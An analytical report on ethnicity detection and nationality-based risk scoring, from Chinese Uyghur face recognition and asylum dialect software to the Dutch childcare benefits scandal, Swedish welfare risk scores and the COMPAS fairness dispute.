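Several Chinese companies have developed software to detect whether a face is Uyghur. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is the Xinjiang region, where the authorities have detained many of them in re-education camps. Much of the documentary evidence comes from IPVM, an American organisation that researches the surveillance industry. Its government director presented the findings to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) explains that developers have to build ethnicity detection separately from face recognition.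 This requires thousands of Uyghur faces labelled by hand, so a company is unlikely to develop the feature by accident.

In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard in which China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, asked for "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published the draft, but a national standard from the same year recommends detecting ethnicity and skin colour, without naming any group. Tenders for public camera networks in Yulin and Suqian, two cities far from Xinjiang, specifically named Uyghurs.

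IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes the best-known document, a confidential test report that Huawei had left on its own website. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, had tested whether face recognition software by Megvii would run on its systems. The evidence on four of the companies is as follows:

| Company | Documents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | January 2018 report of a test that Megvii's "Uyghur alert" passed; July 2018 patent application for classifying passers-by as Han or Uyghur | Replied that this was only a test with no real-world use; later denied developing or selling systems that identify people by ethnic group |
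| Megvii | The same test report; June 2019 patent application that includes a Uyghur category | Replied that its products are not designed to target or label ethnic groups |
| Alibaba | Guide for programmers to a content-moderation service that could report whether a face was Uyghur | Admitted developing the feature, but said that it had remained in testing |
| Dahua | Software kit with a "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" category; documents from 2019 and 2020 offering police "real-time Uyghur warnings" | Deleted the kit from its website after the discovery |

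Huawei's first reply could be true, because a patent application and a test report show only that a company had the idea and that the software ran. Its later denial is harder to reconcile with its patent application. Dahua's documents are stronger evidence because they describe a feature of a police product. China's Foreign Ministry called the Huawei story "purely slander" and said that facial recognition in China targets no ethnic group. The tenders contradict this, and IPVM had by then identified a dozen police departments using Uyghur detection.

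Nobody outside these companies seems to know how often the software is wrong. Healy gives no measured error rates, only a sample result in which software from another company, Kingsoft, gave a 48.7% confidence score that a face was Uyghur. Under ECRI's reasoning about mistaken identity, stopping people whom the software wrongly identifies as Uyghur would still be profiling.

One of Dahua's documents goes on to the second step of imputation, listing types of people the police can track, including "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". The criteria are unknown, but Healy cites reports that a full beard or visits to a mosque can be enough to put someone in this category.

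### Voices

Germany's asylum office, BAMF, has used software since 2017 to identify the dialect of applicants who lack reliable identity papers. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains the procedure. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Farsi and five Arabic dialects, and returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. An official considers whether the result fits the applicant's stated origin.

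The output is a dialect region, which is neither an ethnic group nor a nationality. A Kurdish Syrian and an Arab Syrian might get the same result. Dialects also cross borders, and people who grew up near a border or spent years in transit may speak a mixture.

*Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's answer to a parliamentary question in November 2023, gives the most detailed figures. BAMF used the software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. In tests, the share of Arabic dialects it recognised correctly had risen from about 80% in 2017 to about 87%. BAMF (2022) had put the rate at about 85%, and its most recent claim, quoted by Verfassungsblog, is "up to 85%".

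In the first half of 2023, 19% of the reports did not support what applicants had said about their origin. The share of applicants who lied was very probably lower. Suppose that the software identifies 87% of all speakers correctly, that its mistakes always contradict a true statement, and that it catches every false one. About 7% of applicants would then have given a false origin, and nearly two thirds of the unsupportive reports would concern people who had told the truth. An unsupportive report is therefore weak evidence against an applicant, although the calculation is rough because some mistakes will not count against the applicant and the government warns that officials recorded these figures by hand.

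The German government maintains that the software has no "error rate" as such, because its result is only one clue among several and officials can ask about it at the hearing. But Verfassungsblog objects that dialect is often the only reliable information about where applicants come from, apart from their own account. BAMF also can't say how much weight officials give to the result. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

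BAMF uses a second program to check whether an Arabic name is common in the country an applicant claims to come from. In 2022 its reports supported the claims of 26% of applicants, failed to support those of 25%, and gave no usable indication for the other 49%, so the program is not much help to honest applicants.

Gupta (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*, reports that the Indian state of Maharashtra and IIT Bombay, one of the country's leading engineering institutes, are developing software to identify suspected illegal migrants from Bangladesh, as well as Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. The software will analyse speech patterns, tone and word usage. The project costs 30 million rupees. The state's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, put the tool's success rate at "up to 60%" in January 2026, according to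 The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify ‘illegal Bangladeshis’*.

It is unclear what this percentage measures. If the tool is right about 60% of Bangladeshis and 60% of everyone else, and police use it on 1,000 Bengali speakers, 50 of them from Bangladesh, it will flag 30 Bangladeshis and 380 Indians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are from Bangladesh, would be about 7%. Millions of Indian citizens speak Bengali, and experts told the news site Scroll that the tool could lead to more harassment of working-class Bengali speakers in the state.

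The Tatva's *How Maharashtra plans to use AI to identify suspected illegal migrants* reports that officials promise the result will not be final proof of nationality. Police are supposed to check documents afterwards, which protects a citizen with papers from the worst outcome but not from being singled out because of an accent. Tech Policy Press' *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* reports that several EU countries and Turkey tested dialect recognition after Germany introduced it and decided that it was not "mature enough" to use. Despite its problems, the German software has a much higher stated accuracy than Maharashtra's.

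### Medical images

X-rays don't show skin colour, and radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes software trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Its score is how often it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

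The researchers looked for an obvious clue to race that the software might be using but found none. Predictions based on body-mass index alone scored only 0.55, and those based on breast density or on the patients' diseases each scored 0.61. The software could still predict race after the team filtered out much of the detail in the images.

Lotter (2024) later found, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, that the predictions depend partly on the technical settings used to take and process the images. Some of the signal may therefore come from how hospitals X-rayed different patients rather than from the patients' bodies. That signal would be a proxy like Hodan's postcode, except that no one could see it in the file and delete it.

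A model may be able to learn a patient's race without needing it for its task, so neither study shows that ordinary diagnostic software uses race. But Lotter found that adjusting for the technical differences reduced a known racial gap in missed diagnoses, which suggests that the gap is connected to models' ability to infer race.

### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from applications so that recruiters can't guess an applicant's ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when a language model reads the application. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, all without names, by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

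The language models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.925 and 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Human volunteers who saw all the cues did equally well. The researchers had also deliberately chosen stereotypical cues, such as volunteering at a mosque. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the language cues alone, but its score fell to 0.130 when the researchers removed those too.

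Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their results don't show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the list of languages. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested other cues using 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. On average, nine fairly small models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. The models still tended to name a group in these cases, although they could have answered that they couldn't tell, so they would assign some applicants the wrong ethnicity.

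A German experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired in turn with 40 German and Turkish names. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered words and trained a simple program to predict from the remaining words which kind of name each résumé was written for. The program could reliably tell men's résumés from women's, but was much less successful at telling résumés written for Turkish names from those written for German ones.

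However, the experiments measure different things. The German profiles contained no ethnic cues, so the result shows that the models added few when given a Turkish name. A real applicant's résumé may already mention a Turkish cultural club, and deleting the name would not remove that cue.

It is less clear whether models that infer an applicant's ethnicity also penalize applicants for it. Tan and colleagues found that models generally ranked the Chinese and Caucasian versions above the Malay and Indian ones. Chen and Xiao detected no effect on screening, and any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. However, most of the models they tested shortlisted every applicant, which left little room for a difference to appear.

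## What the code and rules of government risk scores contain

Government files often record people's nationality, so an office rarely needs software to infer where they come from. Its risk score may use nationality openly, or use other features that carry much of the same information. Investigators have read the variables, rules or code of several such scores. The best documented was the Dutch tax authority's, because a national scandal forced the government to explain how it worked.

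### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare, giving them the money in advance and reclaiming any excess later. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. From April 2013 to November 2019, its benefits service also used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check.

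The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), describes the procedure. Each month, the model gave every claim awaiting a decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them. In the meantime, the service paid nothing on new claims, sometimes for months. It kept paying the old amount on existing claims but held back any increase.

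One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials included it partly because of a fraud in which a gang brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at an address and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also found that foreign claimants struggled with the forms and made more mistakes, which could equally have been a reason to help them. The indicator had only two values, so a Swede and a Ghanaian both counted as non-Dutch, while someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. Hodan, who is a citizen of the country she was born in, would also count as Dutch.

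In July 2017, the Dutch tax authority told the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits service conceded that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The AP's July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, draws on scorecards that list the points for each indicator. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two values of the nationality variable are nine points apart, and officials confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk.

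The nine points prove that the model used nationality, but they don't show how many people the service checked because of it. Code alone can't show this, since the effect of a variable depends on the other variables and on who applies. In this case, even the government can't work out the effect afterwards, because the indicators and their weights kept changing and a claimant reached the top of the ranking only by scoring high on several indicators at once.

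### How the model learned, and whom it selected

The model set the points itself, using thousands of claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. It gave the most weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups. One of the strongest was a parent paying only a small share of the childcare bill. The service later added claims that the model had selected to the training data, which risks the kind of feedback loop found in predictive policing. It also added randomly chosen claims, which should have weakened any such loop, but the Ministerie van Financiën doesn't say how many.

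The labels were also unreliable. If parents did not send the documents that staff asked for, or the service failed to record them properly, staff could cut or stop the benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service, examined 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. Staff had requested information in 448 of these cases and received no complete answer in 221, but they sent a reminder in only 71. The model may therefore have learned from claims that were labelled "incorrect" only because a document was missing.

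*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from April 2022, compares the people selected with all claimants. From 2014 to 2019, staff carried out about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people, of whom about 20,000 did not have Dutch nationality.

| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Rent: selected | Rent: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
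| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

Income refers to the claimant's income for childcare benefit and the household's income for rent benefit. Calculated from these shares, the model's selection rate for non-Dutch claimants was roughly six times the rate for Dutch claimants, for both benefits. Of those selected for childcare checks, 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all claimants. The homes of those selected for rent checks had an average of 5.2 registered adults, compared with 1.7 for all claimants.

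The last row of the table concerns the age of the number that residents use in dealings with the state. An adult whose number is two years old has very probably arrived recently, so the indicator was a proxy for foreign origin. Officials knew this, since the service's own privacy assessment described the indicator as a way "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands".

The nationality indicator became less useful as the model learned from more correct claims by foreigners. The service removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. But in one month of 2019, 21.2% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims came from people without Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The other indicators were evidently enough to give many non-Dutch parents high scores. Similarly, the model had no indicator for place of residence,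 but 30.8% of those 1,000 claimants lived in the four largest cities, compared with 12.5% of the others.

The ministry says that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk having to repay the most, which would be a reason to check them early. This may explain much of the income gap, and some of the nationality gap if foreign claimants are poorer, but it doesn't explain why the service needed to know how recently a parent had arrived.

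### What officials and the law did

In one of the scandal's best-known cases, the tax authority classified 317 clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters in 2014. The nationality indicator can't explain this, because almost all of them had dual citizenship and the model would have counted those with a Dutch passport as Dutch. The case began when an anti-fraud team of officials investigated the agency.

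Officials also ran their own searches for particular nationalities. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tax inspectors had noticed false deductions for charitable gifts on the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014, the benefits service responded by retrieving the data of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 people who had claimed for childcare. Its analysts then concluded that any link was more likely with the neighbourhood than with nationality. The tax authority now calls the search disproportionate.

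A month later, the service retrieved the data of all 363 Bulgarians who had claimed childcare benefit in the previous seven months, because two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. It labelled 246 of them risky and decided to send them all a special letter. These searches are much closer to the prejudiced clerk's reasoning than anything in the model, because they began with evidence about a few people and extended suspicion to everyone with the same nationality.

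The model and the anti-fraud team had some connection. In December 2021, the finance ministry told parliament that the team's investigations had not used the model, but it corrected this four months later. The Ministerie van Financiën admits in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that a screening team involved in starting these investigations received the risk scores. Officials had also used the scores to choose addresses for inspections and to look into suspected terrorist financing. The accountancy firm PwC later found that sharing the scores with partner organisations had not directly led the service to cut or stop benefits.

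A check could have severe consequences because the service applied a strict reading of the law until the end of 2019. If a parent received €10,000 in benefit, had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill and paid only €900, the service could reclaim the full €10,000. This harshness predated the model. After investigators raided a fraudulent childminding agency in 2009, the tax authority made the agency's clients repay benefits that the agency had collected in their names, and the courts upheld this.

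The benefits service's 2024 study found no sign that staff treated people more harshly after the model had selected them than after other checks. Staff did telephone claimants or third parties more often in cases selected by the model, in 140 of 1,200 cases compared with 83 of 1,200 in the comparison groups. The evidence is fairly good for childcare benefit but weak for rent benefit, because the study found its comparison group unsuitable. Another weakness is that the service's own staff examined the files, although two outside professors oversaw the work.

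If the finding is right, the model affected who was exposed to the punishment but didn't make the punishment worse. About 5,500 of the 80,000 people it selected are recognised victims of the scandal. That share is misleadingly low, because most of the 80,000 had claimed rent benefit and the compensation scheme is for childcare benefit. About 6,900 of the 26,000 childcare checks, or just over a quarter, were on recognised victims.

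Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) claims that racial and ethnic discrimination was central to the model's design from the start. The nationality indicator and the age of the citizen number support this for foreign nationals and recent immigrants, but they don't show that the model singled out Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities, who were also among the victims. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, which seems fair.

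### The legal and political outcome

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of data protection law. The benefits service had kept records of Dutch parents' second nationalities without needing them, had used nationality in the model, and had used it to search for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification.

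A foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, so the service had a legitimate reason to look at nationality when deciding a claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It used nationality only to estimate risk, and the regulator concluded that a less intrusive method was available. The case also shows that data protection law can cover nationality discrimination, which the EU's directive on racial discrimination excludes. Data protection law requires fair processing, and the regulator held that discriminatory processing is unfair.

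Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found violations of basic principles of the rule of law. The regulator fined the finance minister in December 2021. In 2022, the ministry conceded that the service should never have used the model in this form.

A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. In its report, published by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), the inquiry also blamed members of parliament for promoting the harsh policy on fraud. By the end of 2025, the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average.

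### Nationality in visa, immigration and police scores

Other Dutch agencies also used origin openly. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the foreign ministry scored visa applications from 2015 to 2022, with nationality and gender among the risk indicators. Everyone who applies for a visa is a foreigner, so the score ranked foreigners against each other. Two applicants with the same job, savings and travel plans could get different scores because of how other people from their countries had behaved, or because one was a man and the other a woman. Officials need to know an applicant's nationality to decide whether they need a visa, but the ministry also used it to estimate risk.

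The same chapter reports that from 2011 to 2022, the immigration service used the birthplace and nationality of company owners to predict tax fraud and illegal immigration. It also describes a police system that, during testing, used the percentage of residents with a "non-Western" migration background to predict where crime would occur. The police removed this variable before introducing the system nationally in 2017. Van Schie and colleagues point out that the system still learns from past police reports, so removing the variable doesn't rule out the patrol problem that Lum and Isaac described in Oakland.

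In the Dutch city of Roermond, police ran a project against shoplifting and pickpocketing by travelling groups whom they associated with Eastern Europe. Vice (2020) reports that cameras recorded the number plate, brand, model and year of manufacture of passing cars. A number plate shows where a car is registered but not who is inside it, so a Dutch family in a car with Romanian plates would look like the police's target, while a Romanian gang in a Dutch hire car would not. Amnesty International said that Dutch predictive policing pilots, and this one in particular, violated privacy, the presumption of innocence and the ban on discrimination.

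Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, used a "streaming" tool to grade visa applications red, amber or green, partly on the basis of nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove brought a legal challenge, but the department withdrew the tool in August 2020 before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful. The department promised to redesign the process but did not accept that it had discriminated.

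The Home Office also has a tool for finding "sham" marriages, which couples enter into only for immigration purposes. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) says the tool gives each case a red or green light. Interesting Engineering's *AI employed for crucial decisions in over 8 Whitehall departments* (2023) reports that a Guardian investigation found the tool disproportionately flagged people from Albania, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria. The Home Office replied that it uses the tool to identify possible sham marriages for further scrutiny.

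The cause of the gap in this tool's results is unknown. It could come from a rule about nationality, or from another criterion that more couples from these four countries meet. It could also reflect a real difference in how often such marriages are shams. Finding out would require both the tool's criteria and the results of the follow-up investigations. Chiusi complains that British officials routinely cite national security when they refuse to release information about immigration software.

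An agency's statement that its algorithm does not use nationality doesn't rule out bias against foreigners. Kate Osamor, a Labour member of parliament, suggested that a fraud algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions might have caused many Bulgarians to lose their benefits wrongly. The department replied that the algorithm does not take nationality into account. That may well be true, but the Dutch childcare model continued to rank foreigners as high risk after its nationality indicator was removed.

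### Foreign ties and unusual households in Denmark

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, scores people on their connections abroad, not just their nationality. *How We Did It*, an article by Amnesty International's investigators for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes two of the agency's models, based on redacted documents that the agency released. The agency uses "Model Abroad" to look for fraud in pensions and child benefits. The model rates each person's "foreign affiliation" by their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

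If a benefit depends on living in the country, an agency may have good reason to ask whether a claimant has left, and that reason applies equally to a Danish pensioner who has moved to Spain without telling the agency. A model that counts ties to Turkey but not to Spain mostly singles out people with family outside Europe, which the investigators regard as discrimination on grounds of national origin.

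The second model, "Really Single", is meant to predict whether someone who claims a supplement for single people lives with a partner. The agency's documents include a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. Several of the most heavily weighted inputs concern housing, and one measures how "atypical" the residents of a home are. The law doesn't define an unusual household. The investigators expect the model to affect families with more than two children and homes shared by several generations, which are common among migrants. Their reading of the variable's name is plausible, but the documents don't show how the agency calculates the variable.

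The agency refused to give the investigators full access to its code and data, saying that the data were too sensitive and that disclosure would help fraudsters. When they asked for the ethnic or other demographic make-up of the people it had flagged, the agency said that it had no such data and that it continually overwrites its list of high-risk cases. As a result, nobody outside the agency, and possibly nobody inside it, can tell how many people with foreign ties it has investigated or how many of them had done anything wrong. The Danish authorities also disputed parts of the findings.

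### Rotterdam's model and the constructed profiles

In Rotterdam, reporters could learn more because they obtained the model itself. The city had hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a score for welfare fraud, and used it from 2018. Accenture trained the model on known fraud cases, with 315 variables about each person. Van Schie and colleagues single out neighbourhood and enrolment in a language course as variables related to ethnicity, along with several on motherhood, household composition and past partners.

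The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports got the model by requesting it from the city and tested it on anonymised data about residents. With a working copy, reporters can create a profile of a welfare recipient and change one trait at a time, such as fluency in Dutch, to see whether the score changes. They need to repeat the test on several kinds of people, because in a learned model poor Dutch can affect the scores of a young mother and an older man differently.

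In the tests, a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty was among the profiles with the highest risk scores. Her score was even higher if she was young and spoke limited Dutch. None of these traits is evidence of fraud. Some describe people the welfare system exists to help, and language ability is an obvious proxy for having grown up abroad.

Rotterdam stopped scoring people after an internal investigation. Van Schie and colleagues say this happened in 2021 in one place and in 2023 in another. They argue that the city could have spotted the bias before it used the model by examining the variables against the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated single migrant mothers with suspicion. That seems right for the most obvious variables, and such a review would have taken little work. But a list of 315 variables doesn't show which ones raise the score or by how much, so the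 city needed to run the model to find out. Poor Dutch, for example, could have lowered the score if past investigators had found less fraud among people who spoke the language poorly.

Constructed profiles show how the model would treat a young migrant mother with poor Dutch, but not how many such women live in Rotterdam or how many the city investigated. These numbers matter because a large effect on a rare profile may harm fewer people than a small effect on a common one.

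### Poverty and neighbourhood in France

The score used by France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, is among the most indirect of these scores. The criteria its critics have identified concern poverty and living conditions. People score higher if they have a low income, are unemployed, live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood or spend much of their income on rent. Disabled people who work may also score higher. In October 2024, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the fund from using the score.

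Several of these criteria could work as the postcode does in Hodan's case, if families of North or West African origin are more likely to meet them. The size of that effect is unknown, and because France strictly limits ethnic statistics, the fund's records can't be sorted by ethnicity to measure it. Comparing claimants by nationality or country of birth would be only a partial substitute, because it would miss French citizens born in France to immigrant parents, who may live in the same neighbourhoods and get the same scores.

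## What case records show about who is flagged

Auditors have obtained results, sorted by people's origin, from checks on a parental benefit in Sweden and a student grant in the Netherlands. These records show whom the agencies investigated and how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Swedish parents who miss work to look after a sick child can claim a benefit that replaces just under 80% of their pay. Until the end of 2012, they needed a certificate that the child had been absent from preschool. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, then developed a risk score to make up for the loss of the certificate (Försäkringskassan, *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning*, 2018). After a pilot in 2013 and 2014, the score became the agency's main way of choosing whom to check. The number of claims checked at random fell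 from 93,150 in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017.

In 2018, the inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the score did not treat applicants equally, which the agency disputed. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later asked the agency for the data behind that conclusion. The agency refused, but the inspectorate released the same dataset. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes what the reporters found in it.

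The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The data show whether investigators found a mistake in each person's application, but not whether the person made it on purpose.

The reporters compared groups on several measures, and three matter most here. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the model picked for investigation. The false positive rate is the share of people who had made no mistake whom the model picked. Precision is the share of the people it picked who had made a mistake. The table shows how many times higher each rate was for the first group than for the second.

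| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign and Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | about 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as the others. But the model's selections were more often correct for parents with a foreign background than for other parents.

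The agency would not disclose the model's inputs, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The model may have used country of birth, or it may have used income or education, which show even larger gaps and could act as proxies. The inspectorate supplied a separate dataset for each characteristic, and outsiders can't link them, so the reporters couldn't compare, for example, graduates with a foreign background and graduates with a Swedish one.

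### What the random sample adds

The cases that the model selected are enough to calculate its precision, but they contain no information about the parents it did not select, so Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate figures for all applicants. For example, 43.94% of the people in the sample were men, so it estimated that 429,614 of the 977,730 applicants in 2017 were men. In the same way, it estimated how many people in each group had made no mistake, a number needed to calculate the false positive rate.

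These ratios compare small probabilities. The model selected only about 0.5% of applicants, so even among honest parents with a foreign background, the great majority were not investigated that year.

Random checks can also show whether a score works. According to Försäkringskassan, random checks in 2017 found errors in 359 of 1,065 claims, or 34%. Among 7,401 people whom the agency selected by risk that year, a slightly different set from the reporters', the figure was 64%. The score was clearly better than chance, although this comparison slightly overstates its advantage because the agency checked several claims from some of these people, which gave it more chances to find an error.

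The reported ratios also suggest that mistakes were more common among parents with a foreign background. Suppose the model's precision was 70% for them and 58% for everyone else, which fits both the reported ratio and the agency's overall figure. If both groups had made mistakes equally often, selecting foreign-background parents 2.5 times as often would have made their false positive rate about 1.8 times as high (2.5 × 30% ÷ 42%). The actual ratio of 2.4 implies that a smaller share of the foreign-background group was free of mistakes. A similar calculation for women gives about 1.7, which matches the reporters' figure, and women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men.

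A mistake is not necessarily fraud, however. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019) re-examined 1,013 of the random claims from 2017. The agency had originally found errors in 269, but reduced that to 257 after some parents produced evidence from employers or preschools. In 38 of these cases, the error was a matter of minutes. Reviewers suspected intent in 154 cases, but one sign they relied on was that a parent hadn't replied when the agency pointed out the error. A parent might also fail to reply because they struggle with official letters in Swedish. The review attributes many of the remaining errors to complicated rules and the agency's own unclear information.

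The higher rate of mistakes also explains only part of the gap in selection. Lighthouse Reports tested whether each group's share of the people selected matched its share of the people with mistakes in the random sample. People with a foreign background made up a larger share of those selected than of those with mistakes. Even an accurate score will often fail this test when groups differ in risk, because ranking turns small differences in risk into large differences in who gets checked. Failing the test shows that the burden on the group was out of proportion to its mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the score was inaccurate.

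Precision can help show whether an agency suspects one group on weaker evidence than another, because checks based on weaker evidence tend to find less. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, cites a study of drug investigations that shows this pattern. When the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, police closed about 30% of cases on the ground that no crime had taken place, compared with about 15% when she was born in the Nordic countries. The benefit model shows the opposite pattern for people with a foreign background, which suggests that it didn't flag them on weaker evidence. This isn't conclusive, because a high average can include many weak cases close to the cut-off.

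### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

The dispute over which measure to use goes back to COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as future criminals. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected both the results and the way ProPublica had measured bias.

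ProPublica objected to false positives, while defenders of such scores usually cite precision. If defendants with a high score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, a judge can interpret the score the same way for everyone. Researchers responded to the dispute by listing dozens of definitions of fairness, and Lighthouse Reports notes that some of them are incompatible.

A formula shows why. If p is the share of a group that has really broken the rule, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of those rule-breakers whom the score misses, then:

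false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

The formula is only a count of people. The score correctly flags a share of the group equal to p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying that share by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − p converts this to a share of the innocent.

Suppose that two groups have 3,000 people each, and that 30% of the first group and 20% of the second actually broke a rule. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags broke the rule, and the score misses half of those who did.

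| | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged correctly | 450 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 300 | 200 |
| Did not break the rule | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 8.3% |

The score is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of rule-breakers in each, yet an innocent member of the group with the higher true rate of rule-breaking is 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. An office could reduce that group's false positive rate to 8.3% by flagging fewer of its members. But if precision stayed at 0.6, the office would catch only 29% of the group's rule-breakers, compared with 50% in the other group.

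Neither side in such a dispute is making a mathematical error. Precision matters to an official deciding how much to trust a flag. The false positive rate matters more to someone like Hodan, who did nothing wrong and wants to know whether her background makes a check more likely. Both measures are only as reliable as the labels.

The conflict between equal precision and equal false positive rates disappears if the score predicts perfectly or if the groups make mistakes at the same rate. In Sweden, women made no more mistakes than men, so the agency didn't have to choose between the two measures, yet its model did worse for women on both. The evidence of unfairness is therefore stronger for women than for people with a foreign background, for whom a difference in true rates probably explains some of the gap.

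### The Swedish agency's defence

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the reporters' calculations. It argued that wrongly selecting someone does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also pointed out that its models are more accurate than random selection, and that banks, insurers and shops use risk-based checks too. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency adds that people who are entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the system flags them.

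The agency's figures support its claim about accuracy, but the claim that an investigation does no harm is hard to accept. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, investigations delay payments and have left some parents unable to afford essentials. Amnesty International reports that people the system wrongly flagged complained of delays and legal hurdles.

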